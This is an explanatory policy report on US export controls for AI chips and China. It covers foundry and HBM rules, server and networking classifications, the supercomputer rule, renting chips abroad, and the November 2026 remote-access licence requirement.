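A Chinese company can also try to design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. The foreign direct product rule covers such a chip if it exceeds the limits in 3A090, so the foundry needs a licence to deliver it. But the foundry may not know how powerful the finished chip will be. It works from the customer's design files. Performance is hard to determine from these files, and the foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse them.

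In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors plus HBM as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order pieces of silicon with 45 billion transistors each and have a packaging company join two of them into a product with 90 billion, without the foundry seeing anything above 50 billion.

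BIS said this danger was "not hypothetical" and that it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 therefore reversed the starting assumption. If a foundry makes a logic chip that counts as advanced under the tool rules, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a. The foundry or packaging company then needs a licence to send it anywhere in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption. The 2025 rule offered three ways to do so:

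1. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or qualifies as an "authorized" one.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other D:5 countries or Macau, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same confirmation.

The rule allowed somewhat higher transistor counts in later years for products without HBM. BIS chose these tests because companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can work with the packaging company to determine how many transistors the finished product contains. Neither test measures AI performance directly, so the presumption also covers large chips made for other purposes.

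A designer could be authorized only if its headquarters were in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and if neither it nor its ultimate parent was based in a D:5 country or Macau. It also had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. From 13 April 2026, it also needed to have applied for approved status, and its authorized status would lapse 180 days after it applied. This let established designers continue their business for a time without leaving the easier status open indefinitely.

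A Chinese designer cannot qualify as authorized. Suppose it wants TSMC to make a phone processor with 20 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could overcome the presumption that the chip is restricted by packaging it in Taiwan and confirming the transistor count. If the chip had 40 billion transistors and HBM, TSMC would need a licence. The rule left Chinese companies some access to advanced foreign manufacturing, as long as the chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

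In November 2026 BIS narrowed these routes for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, which routes remain depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that the change sharply reduces the use of approved packaging companies as a fast track for designers in third countries. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

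Suppliers in allied countries bear part of the cost. Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies could lose orders from genuine designers in Southeast Asia as well as from Chinese fronts. BIS is taking comments on the change until 19 January 2027. As foreign routes narrow, Chinese designers must rely more on SMIC and other domestic foundries, which have to make advanced chips without EUV machines.

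## Which servers, memory, networking, power and cooling equipment are restricted?

A civilian Chinese data centre whose owner isn't on the Entity List can buy most of its equipment from American suppliers without a licence. Suppliers need a licence for servers that contain controlled AI chips, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately and for some of the switches that join computers into a cluster. They generally don't need one for power and cooling equipment. But a cluster above a certain size counts as a "supercomputer", and sellers then need a licence even for ordinary processors.

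### Servers

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, and the circuit boards and components inside them, if they contain a chip controlled under 3A090. Without this entry, a company could avoid the chip control by installing the chip in a server before shipping it. Exporters can use the same notification exception for the weaker machines, listed in 4A090.b, as for the weaker chips.

One controlled chip is enough to bring in the whole server, but the entry does not add together chips that are each below the limits. Before April 2025, a server with eight H20s had a combined TPP of

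8 × 2,368 = 18,944.

That is more than the score of an H100, yet the server was outside 4A090 because no single chip in it crossed the line.

A server can also fit several entries on the control list at once. Most servers encrypt data, for example, and mass-market encryption products fall under 5A992, which normally requires no licence for China. The October 2022 rule dealt with such overlaps in a general phrase covering any other listed item that matched the performance of 3A090 or 4A090. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that phrase with ".z" paragraphs in nine entries. A mass-market server containing an H200 now falls under 5A992.z and needs a licence, just as it would under 4A090.

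BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the agency's guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China covers servers and other products containing the most powerful chips, as well as the chips themselves. Sales of such servers to China needed a licence with or without the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule's end in November 2026 did not affect them.

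### High-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024 a Chinese company could import HBM and package it beside an AI chip of its own design. China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, according to BIS, which added paragraph 3A090.c to slow their production. The test is

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres.

Memory needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth density, meaning bandwidth divided by area, is above 2 GB/s per mm². A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 GB/s and covers roughly 110 mm², so its density is about 7.4. A chip of ordinary DDR5 server memory moves about 6 GB/s in a package of around 100 mm², for a density of about 0.06. Every HBM stack in production when BIS set the limit exceeded it. BIS used density, as it did for AI chips, so that designers could not avoid the limit by using a larger number of small stacks.

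The direct product rule for AI chips extends this control to foreign-made HBM, including stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix. Sellers also need a licence to supply HBM to a Chinese-headquartered company in another country. BIS's default is to approve sales to plants in China owned by non-Chinese companies and to deny the rest.

An exception covers HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm², which in practice means old products. An early HBM2 stack, at 256 GB/s and about 92 mm², has a density of 2.8. The seller must be based in the United States or one of a group of mostly allied countries. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. The finished product generally has to stay below the limits for AI chips.

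If the packaging company is not American or allied, it must send the finished products back to the seller, which counts the memory stacks in them. A shortfall of more than 1 per cent is a red flag. For example, a seller that ships 10,000 stacks and gets back products containing 9,880 has a shortfall of 1.2 per cent. The seller must resolve the red flag before releasing the products or shipping more HBM to those customers. If it can't, it must report the red flag to BIS within 60 days.

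Paragraph 3A090.c does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. BIS considers the controls on the combined chip sufficient. HBM packaged with a permitted chip, such as a licensed H200, can therefore enter China without a separate licence. BIS's reasoning assumes that nobody buys the package to remove the memory. To prevent a simpler workaround, BIS still requires a licence for HBM attached to a logic chip that only controls the memory.

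BIS does not appear to have changed the HBM thresholds since 2024, and Morrison Foerster notes that the data-centre control of November 2026 does not cover HBM. A temporary general licence allows some HBM to enter China for products that Chinese companies will not use for advanced computing. Under the 2024 rule, the licence expires on 31 December 2026.

### Processors and storage

General-purpose processors, or CPUs, run the operating system and prepare data for the AI chips. CPUs in ordinary servers usually fall under 3A991 or 5A992, and the servers under 4A994 or 5A992. Apart from the .z items, these entries carry only anti-terrorism controls, which require licences for a few countries such as North Korea but not for China. Sales of CPUs to military customers can still need a licence.

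A much more powerful computer can fall under 4A003, which generally does require a licence for China. The measure here is "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. According to the eCFR, sellers multiply an ordinary processor's peak speed by 0.3 and a specialised "vector" processor's by 0.9, and the limit is 70 trillion weighted operations per second. If a server has two ordinary CPUs that each perform 12 trillion operations per second, its score is

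2 × 12 × 0.3 = 7.2.

That is about a tenth of the limit. Machines connected only through a local network are counted separately, so a hall full of such servers does not exceed it either.

Hard drives and solid-state drives generally need no licence. Storage systems with strong encryption can fall under 5A002, a stricter entry than 5A992. Sellers can often still use a licence exception for encryption products.

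### Switches and optical links

Training a model across many servers requires a fast network, and the rules for networking equipment are less clear. Routers, ordinary network switches, most optical links and long optical fibres fall under 5A991, which covers items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. As with storage, a switch that encrypts customers' traffic may fall under 5A002.

4A003.g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s in each direction, and this equipment needs a licence for China. That threshold is very low by current standards, since a 400-gigabit port carries 50 GB/s each way. Classification therefore depends mostly on what the maker designed the switch to do. An Ethernet switch for general office and cloud use is easy to place in 5A991. A switch developed to let thousands of AI chips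 work as a single machine is harder to classify, and a careful exporter would ask BIS.

The paragraph does not cover network cards, passive cables or the connections inside a computer. The links between eight AI chips in one server therefore don't need their own licence, though the server itself may need one.

### Power and cooling

Standard transformers, generators, batteries and cooling units are not on the control list. Any that are subject to the EAR are classified as EAR99, and an ordinary Chinese data centre can buy them freely. Exporters still have to check unusual models, because some corrosion-resistant pumps and heat exchangers are on the list for their possible use in making chemical weapons.

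Equipment is usually not restricted just because a supplier designed it for an AI server. Entry 4A090 covers components that contain a controlled chip, and a pump or a metal cooling plate contains none. However, 4A003 can cover parts specially designed for computers above its own performance limit, so a supplier of custom parts should check that entry too.

BIS again left power and cooling equipment unrestricted in November 2026. The new data-centre rule covers AI chips, the machines that contain them, and related software and technology. China has large industries making transformers and cooling equipment, so an American restriction would probably cost suppliers sales without delaying many data centres. Restrictions can still apply when the buyer is on the Entity List, as they did when Exyte supplied EAR99 flowmeters to SMIC's subsidiary.

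### The supercomputer rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted items for supercomputers in China, regardless of who owns the supercomputer. It extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres.

A supercomputer, as BIS define it, is a computing system that can theoretically reach 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. For a rack measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, the volume limit works out at

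41,600 ÷ (4 × 4 × 6.5) = 400 racks.

The volume can include empty floor between the racks, so a hall with aisles would hold fewer.

These thresholds come from scientific computing, which needs very precise numbers. AI training mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so a chip's AI performance is a poor guide to how many chips make a supercomputer. An H200 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. The H20 is very weak at 64-bit arithmetic but can perform 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,550 of them reach the 200-petaflop limit. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, either cluster would fit easily within the volume.

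Once a system qualifies as a supercomputer, sellers need a licence for some items that otherwise don't require one, according to *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). These items include chips in 3A991, computers in 4A994, and chips and computers in 5A992. The control applies if the seller knows that the item will help to build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. No licence exception is available. BIS presumes it will deny an application from a Chinese buyer, but it reviews the case individually if an unrestricted foreign product would do the same job.

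The rule may also affect the workstation graphics cards that Chinese internet companies have ordered by the million. Suppose a card performs 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second and falls under 5A992. Together, 2,500 of these cards would reach 200 petaflops, so a seller who knew they were going into one system would need a licence, even though 3A090 exempts each card. The buyer could argue that cards answering separate users' questions do not form a single system. BIS's description of a typical supercomputer as having "thousands of closely coupled compute cores" gives that argument some support, but BIS has set no test for how closely the parts must work together.

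The supercomputer rule does not cover equipment classified as 5A991 or EAR99. An American supplier could therefore sell ordinary optical fibre and cooling units for a Chinese supercomputer without a licence if the owner was not on the Entity List.

### A cluster in China, item by item

Suppose an unlisted Chinese internet company wants to build a cluster of 1,024 H200s. It needs 128 AI servers, which fill 32 racks, and 40 ordinary servers for storing and preparing data. The table assumes that all the imported equipment is subject to the EAR.

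| Equipment | Licence needed to import it? | Made in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 128 servers with eight H200s each | Yes, under 4A090 or a .z paragraph | Yes, with weaker AI chips from Huawei and others |
| HBM | No separate licence inside the H200s; yes if bought as loose stacks | In limited quantities |
| 40 ordinary servers | No | Yes |
| Ordinary memory and storage drives | No, though some encrypted storage needs an exception | Yes |
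| General-purpose Ethernet switches | Usually no | Yes |
| Switches specially designed to combine computers | Yes, if they fall under 4A003.g | Yes, including Huawei's own systems |
| Network cards, optical links and fibre | Usually no | Yes |
| Transformers, batteries and generators | No | Yes |
| Chillers, pumps and cooling plates | No | Yes |

The company could get everything except the AI servers, and perhaps the specialised switches, without asking Washington. At this size the cluster is also below the supercomputer limits. The AI chips supply

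1,024 × 67 trillion ≈ 69 petaflops

of 64-bit performance, and the ordinary processors add only a few more.

If the company then doubles the cluster to 2,048 H200s in the same hall, the chips supply about 137 petaflops and the system counts as a supercomputer. An American supplier would now need a licence to provide another ordinary server, or a replacement processor for one of the original 40. Fibre, cooling equipment and a switch classified under 5A991 would still not need a licence, but a similar switch under 5A992 might, because of its encryption.

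The company could avoid the licence for AI servers by buying Huawei's instead. But the supercomputer rule might still apply, because its definition counts total performance regardless of who made the chips. If the Huawei cluster crossed either threshold, the company would have to find Chinese or other unrestricted suppliers for its ordinary servers too, or hope that BIS granted a licence.

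## How does renting AI chips abroad differ from owning them in China?

A Chinese company that cannot import 1,024 H200s can still rent the same number in another country. Until 19 November 2026, it could usually do so without anyone applying for a US licence, and it could rent newer chips that BIS would almost certainly have stopped it from buying. Large rentals now need a licence.

Chinese companies had four main ways to use American AI chips, and the law before that date treated them very differently.

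| Arrangement | US licence needed before 19 November 2026? | What the company keeps if Washington cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| It owns chips in China | Yes | The chips it already has |
| Its foreign subsidiary owns chips abroad | Yes | The chips, unless the host country intervenes |
| It rents chips from a non-Chinese operator abroad | Generally no | Any models and data it has copied |
| It uses another company's model online | Generally no | Any answers it has saved |

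Even for the H200, which BIS would consider licensing for China, licence applications faced a presumption of denial if the buyer was a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Renting avoided the licence requirement because a non-Chinese operator bought the chips. An operator from Japan or Singapore could generally install them in Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence and then sell computing time to a customer in Shanghai.

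A company that uses a model through a website or programming interface never deals with the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to offer their models in China, though the EAR does not require this.

### Why renting did not count as an export

The legal basis for renting was a January 2009 letter from BIS to a company that had asked whether the EAR covered cloud computing. BIS replied that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends data and instructions to a machine and gets results back, while the chips stay where they are.

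BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The provider would also not normally count as the exporter if a customer abroad took the results out of the United States. For a company training AI, those results are the weights of the finished model.

Renting was still subject to some limits. Software or unpublished manuals that a provider sends its customers can be exports in their own right. The restrictions on US persons also cover services, so an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. But the company that wrote to BIS said it could not see what programs its customers ran, and a provider in that position will rarely know that its service would be used in this way.

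The letter also addressed an early licence exception that let companies export certain computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. BIS said that this condition still applied if the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service. The condition did not apply where jobs moved among so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. BIS could therefore attach conditions to the computers used to provide a cloud service, even though it did not regulate the service itself. It did so again in January 2026, when it required buyers of H200s in China to screen their remote customers.

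BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software, but noted that the exchange might still involve an export of technology. This was its third opinion on cloud services, according to the legal commentator DeButts (2014). The reasoning also fits an online AI model, because the customer sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on the server.

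The opinions are reasonable readings of a law about exports, but BIS wrote them before anyone could rent thousands of restricted chips for a few months and take away a model that would have been very hard to train at home. BIS kept its position until November 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until then, US export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access to places where exporting the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

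### The headquarters rule

Chinese companies could not get the same freedom by buying chips through subsidiaries abroad, because of the headquarters rule of November 2023. Adding holding companies in between does not avoid the rule, which also applies based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and some exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it did. Data-centre operators acting in good faith could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice.

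China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, but trade lawyers saw the US guidance on AI chips as a clarification (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

The rule gave Chinese companies a strong reason to use chips held by someone else. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies could easily get access to high-end Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, either by buying computing power or by installing their own server cabinets. Installing cabinets that contained controlled chips would have needed a licence.

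Renting and owning can look much alike in practice. A Singaporean company might own the chips in a hall that a Chinese company runs, and reserve all of them for one Chinese customer for five years. BIS's guidance covers chips that are "for" companies headquartered in China, and an official could argue that these chips qualify. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Lawyers generally understood renting to be lawful, but BIS may not accept that every past deal was.

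### Earlier attempts to limit renting

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain powerful models. The government would have learned more about who was renting chips, but Chinese companies could have kept renting them. The department never put the proposal into effect.

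The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit the supply of chips in the countries where Chinese companies might rent them. It divided the world into three tiers, with close allies in the first and China in the third. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier could import advanced chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. In H100s, that is

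790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

A country that aligned its own export controls with those of the United States could have up to twice as many chips. Cloud companies from the United States and other first-tier countries could also build beyond the cap if the US government vetted them, which would have shifted construction towards companies it could supervise more easily. The cap was a blunt way to limit renting because it applied to Switzerland as well as Malaysia and restricted customers with no connection to China.

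BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also included the control on model weights, the only one of these measures that directly targeted moving a trained model across a border. It covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control would not have applied to a Chinese developer that trained a model abroad and then published it for anyone to download. Industry and allied governments protested against the whole Diffusion Rule.

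When BIS dropped its rule on AI chip exports in May 2025, it warned foreign companies that they could be put on the Entity List for training models on behalf of a Chinese-headquartered company if those models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This applied even if they had violated no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The threat is serious for a data-centre operator because a listing could end its supply of Nvidia chips. But the warning was much narrower than a control on renting. A Chinese company training a shopping assistant or a general chatbot could argue that the warning didn't cover its work, and an operator that did not monitor its customers would struggle to tell whether that was true.

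Congress has tried to change the definition of an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a revised version in 2025, which the House also passed, but it had not become law as of mid-November 2026. Lawler argued that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

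The bill would let BIS regulate remote access as it regulates physical exports, with civil and criminal penalties, but it would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules. Its main advantage over a control on exported chips is that it would also cover data centres inside the United States. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that a chip sale within the United States is not an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's American subsidiary. If Washington blocked only overseas rentals, Chinese companies could try to rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

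### How much Chinese companies rented

Only the cloud companies could say how much computing power their Chinese customers rent, and they do not publish it. The best outside estimates are measured in "H100-equivalents", which express each chip's peak 8-bit speed as a multiple of the H100's.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. By its estimate, that is more than a third of the 2.8 million they could use in total, and more than they got from any other single source. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million.

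King's lower figure comes from reported rentals. For the upper figure, King takes the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip suppliers sold between 2022 and 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that leading American AI developers use. The remaining 9 million is roughly the total that was available to rent, so Chinese companies would have had to rent all of it to reach the upper figure. King thinks the true amount is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate.

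ChinaTalk gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes, added an allowance for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew values at random from these ranges. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. In a second estimate, ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need and also got 2.8 million. This supports the total but provides little evidence of how much of it was rented.

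Even the lower figures are large compared with what Chinese companies own. At the end of 2025 they owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. King calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI computing power by more than 60 per cent.

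Few of the deals behind these estimates have a published chip count. Tan cites two that do. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which belong to the same Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the two deals together come to

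(2,300 + 15,000) × 2.5 ≈ 43,000 H100-equivalents.

This is less than 7 per cent of King's lower figure, so most of the estimated total depends on clusters whose size outsiders have had to infer. Still, in a middle-tier country, the Tencent deal alone would have used up more than two-thirds of the basic cap under the AI Diffusion Rule.

Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres by late 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20 chip. The timing suggests that tighter limits on owning chips in China pushed some demand abroad.

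ByteDance also obtained Nvidia chips through the company Aolani Cloud. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that also supplies computing power to Chinese companies, is under investigation for suspected chip diversion.

Much of the capacity being built in the region will serve Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts, according to Tan. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were themselves expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that Chinese developers have also negotiated for access to Nvidia's newer Rubin systems.

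Much less is known about rentals inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably happen, but that Chinese companies prefer other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though their attempts don't prove that they got it.

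### What a renter can lose and what it can take home

A company that owns chips in China can keep using them even if Washington later tightens export controls, which can stop new deliveries and make repairs harder but cannot easily remove working chips from a Chinese data centre. A renter can lose access as soon as the operator closes its account. Even before November 2026, Washington could pressure an operator by threatening to blacklist it or block its next order of chips.

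Losing access matters less once training is finished. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The whole model is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one billion bits a second, copying it to China takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The developer could also carry it on a portable drive. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that the controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

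The timing of a cut-off therefore matters a lot. If a developer renting 15,000 B200s for a 90-day training run loses access on day 60, it loses the last third of the run, but it can keep the copies of the partly trained model that are routinely saved during training. If it loses access on day 91, it already has the finished model and loses only the chance to train the next one there. That loss still matters because models go out of date within months.

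Distance is probably not much of an obstacle to large-scale training on rented chips abroad, although ChinaTalk cites delays over long-distance connections as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can do it. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, while the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect results. Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models this way.

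Where the chips are and how far they are from users matter more when a developer runs a model for customers than when it trains one. Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad discourage companies from serving customers in China on foreign chips. Companies also need chips for as long as people use the model, so losing access to rented chips would interrupt the service at once. A company can avoid this by training the model abroad and running it on weaker chips in China.

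Rented chips are also less useful to the Chinese military than owned ones. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions may need chips on site, while remote chips are enough for training advanced models and analysing intelligence. Renting would also require the military to trust a foreign operator with its data. But if a civilian company has trained a suitable model abroad and brought it home, the military could use it without logging in to a foreign server.

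American officials can, in principle, learn something about what Chinese companies do on rented machines. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they have the technical means to do so. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. This power is most useful when the operator is American. Many of the known rentals are with operators in Asia, so Washington probably learns less about those.

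### Whether to treat renting like owning

Those who want to treat renting chips abroad and owning them in China alike point out that the chips do the same calculations in either case. In their view, if Washington blocks the sale of 15,000 B200s to Tencent because the chips could help train dangerous systems, it makes little sense to let Tencent rent 15,000 B200s abroad to train the same systems. BIS adopted this view in November 2026 and called its new licence requirement "a logical extension of existing controls".

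Renting also weakens Washington's position in negotiations. An offer to license H200 exports is worth less to Beijing if Chinese companies can already rent better chips. There is also a commercial argument against allowing rentals, since Chinese developers use rented American chips to build models that compete with American ones.

Opponents of controls on renting argue that renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on hardware that Washington can still influence. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, a complete cut-off would remove more than a third of their computing power. Tan explains the case for saving that threat for a crisis, because Washington can use it only once before Chinese developers adapt and Beijing pushes its own chips harder.

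China could also retaliate. After BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in 2025, Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, though American tariffs were also a reason. According to Tan, China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets of the kind the US defence industry needs. South-East Asian governments would resent American rules for data centres on their own soil. Some operators might also turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, but this risk is limited for now because China has few AI chips to spare for export.

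Enforcement would also be hard. A customer can rent through a shell company, disguise its location or split its work across several data centres. Operators would have to do most of the checking, because BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware. Tan suggests concentrating on organisations linked to the Entity List and on customers who rent more than a set amount.

A minimum amount would spare most ordinary customers, but setting it requires knowing how much computing power is dangerous. Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could adapt a leading model but fell far short of what training a new one would take. That may be true of the largest models in 2026, but a cluster of this size is not negligible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, a strong model when it came out in late 2024, on 2,048 of the slower H800s.

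The case for treating renting like owning is strongest for large training runs, because the developer keeps the trained model after the rental ends. It is weaker for inference, where the customer depends on the operator every day and a later cut-off would still hurt. Supporters of waiting to restrict rentals tend to understate the risk that Chinese developers will meanwhile finish models that Washington cannot take back.

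Much of the case for waiting also assumes that American officials know which chips Chinese customers are renting. If officials don't know which data centres those customers use, they cannot judge how much a cut-off would hurt or gather much intelligence from them. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have supplied some of that information without banning anything, but would have missed many of the independent foreign operators that Chinese companies used.

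## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access forbid, and what does it leave open?

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule, which added section 744.24 to the EAR, does not ban Chinese companies from renting chips. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power abroad without anyone applying for a licence, and they can rent as many chips as they like inside the United States.

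BIS issued the rule in "interim final" form, which let it skip much of the usual rulemaking process (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is therefore already in force, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may still change it.

### A control on deliveries

Section 744.24 is an end-use control, so it applies when someone delivers chips for a restricted purpose or starts using them for one. The rule does not treat renting remote access to chips as an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without overturning it entirely.

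A licence requirement arises when all of these conditions hold:

1. The goods are AI chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, or equivalent products in the ".z" paragraphs. Related software and technology also count, but separate HBM does not.
2. Someone exports or re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country.
3. That person knows they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly.
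4. The computing power is for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers containing 1,024 H200s to a Japanese operator in Osaka, which has promised a company in Shanghai remote access to all of them. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832, for a total of about 16.2 million. Before November, the manufacturer could generally deliver the servers without a licence, but now it needs one if it knows about the Shanghai contract.

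As in the tool rules, "knowledge" includes having reason to know. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and gets convincing false answers may not have the knowledge the rule requires.

The supplier also cannot rely on the de minimis rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the control still applies to a US-origin chip after a foreign company builds it into its own product. An American AI chip inside a foreign server would therefore need a licence for a restricted data centre even if the server passed the ordinary 25 per cent test. BIS also kept the worldwide direct product rule for AI chips.

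### How much is 12 million TPP?

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so the limit is the same for both:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

757 H100s stay just below the 12 million limit, and one more exceeds it. A Chinese customer could therefore use at most 94 eight-chip servers. If a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes, the limit is roughly 300 B200s.

The known rentals are much larger. By the same conversion, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are nearly eight times the limit, and the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's Japanese contract are about 50 times the limit.

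A customer can still do a lot with 758 H100s. Each can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, though in practice a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the cluster would perform

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

For comparison, DeepSeek reported that it used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed. On 758 chips, the same job would take

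2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours,

or about five months. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model that was strong in late 2024 without going meaningfully over the limit. The best models of 2026 take far more computing than V3 did, and a developer that needed years for each attempt would fall behind. BIS says it set the control at a level of computing power that developers can use to train or run advanced models, and for training the largest ones 12 million TPP looks low enough.

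One weakness is that TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A customer that keeps 757 H100s for a year uses about 276,000 chip-days and stays below the limit. Another that takes 3,000 H100s for a week uses 21,000 chip-days and goes over it, despite getting less than a tenth as much computing. The rule therefore favours customers who can spread their computing over a longer period. Unless BIS lowers the limit, the rule also becomes more permissive as developers find ways to train better models with the same computing power.

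### Several customers and linked sites

The limit appears to apply to the combined total for all of a data centre's restricted customers. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing power supplied to "companies" from these countries. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese start-ups using 400 H100s each would put their host over the limit. The start-ups might not know about each other, so the operator would have to track the total.

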